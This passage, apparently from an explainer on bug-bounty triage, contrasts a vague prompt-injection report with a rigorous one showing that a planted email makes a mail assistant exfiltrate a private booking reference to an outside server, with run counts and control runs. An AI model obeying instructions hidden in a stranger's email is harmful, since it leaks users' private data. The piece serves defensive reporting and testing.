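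The product is in scope, but the report is incomplete. It doesn't include the email, the account, the time or the conversation's ID, so the triager can neither repeat the test nor look it up. The reporter pasted the text into the chat, which doesn't establish whether a stranger could have delivered it. Nothing shows that HX4471 was ever in the mailbox, and the assistant's confirmation is only more generated text. The report gives no count to support "100%", and its claims about passwords and bank details are speculation.

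The triager asks for the conversation's ID, the original email and the receiving server's log. The reporter replies with two pages about the dangers of prompt injection but provides none of the requested evidence, so the triager closes the report as unconfirmed.

Another report arrives on Thursday:

| Part | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| Claim | A stranger's email can make the mail assistant send a booking reference from another message to an outside server. |
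| Product | Assistant version 4.2 in the browser, 1–2 December 2026; personal account, outside images on, saved memories off |
| Starting positions | The attacker knows only the victim's email address. The victim has a private hotel confirmation in the mailbox. |
| Steps | The attacker sends the attached email. The victim opens a new conversation and asks for a summary of the day's mail, without clicking anything else. |
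| Expected result | The assistant summarises the mail and sends nothing to outside servers. |
| Observed result | In run 1, the receiving server logged a request at 10:42:07 UTC containing k7q2m9x4tb3z from the confirmation and w5d8r1hn6yc0 from the planted email. |
| Evidence | Original email, streamed response, HAR file and server log for run 1, with hashes; conversation IDs and markers for all runs |
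| Attempts | The private marker arrived within ten minutes in 13 of 20 runs. Nine earlier versions of the email produced 2 leaks in 31 runs, which are not in this total. |
| Control runs | Without the instructions, no private marker arrived in 20 runs. Without the confirmation, none arrived in 20 runs, but the assistant sent an invented reference in three. With the address in a plain email, a link scanner visited it in all 20 runs, never with the private marker. |
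| Gaps | The mailbox search is an inference from the markers. Nobody has tested passwords or attachments. |

This report claims much less, but the triager can check nearly all of it. The control runs also address two possible objections. If the log had recorded only visits, the link scanner's visits would have looked like 20 leaks, and without a marker, the three invented references would have looked real.

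The triager looks up run 1 by its conversation ID. The application trace shows that the assistant retrieved both messages, which fills the gap the reporter had identified. The company then puts its own marker in a victim account and asks the reporter to send the planted email. The reporter returns the correct marker. In six more attempts, the triager sees four leaks, which is consistent with 13 in 20. The company accepts the report as a leak of message contents that needs no click, and leaves passwords out of the finding until someone tests them.

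Both reporters had found the same flaw. Google, for example, pays only the first person to report a flaw. Under that rule, including a conversation ID in Monday's report might have earned the person who sent it the whole bounty.
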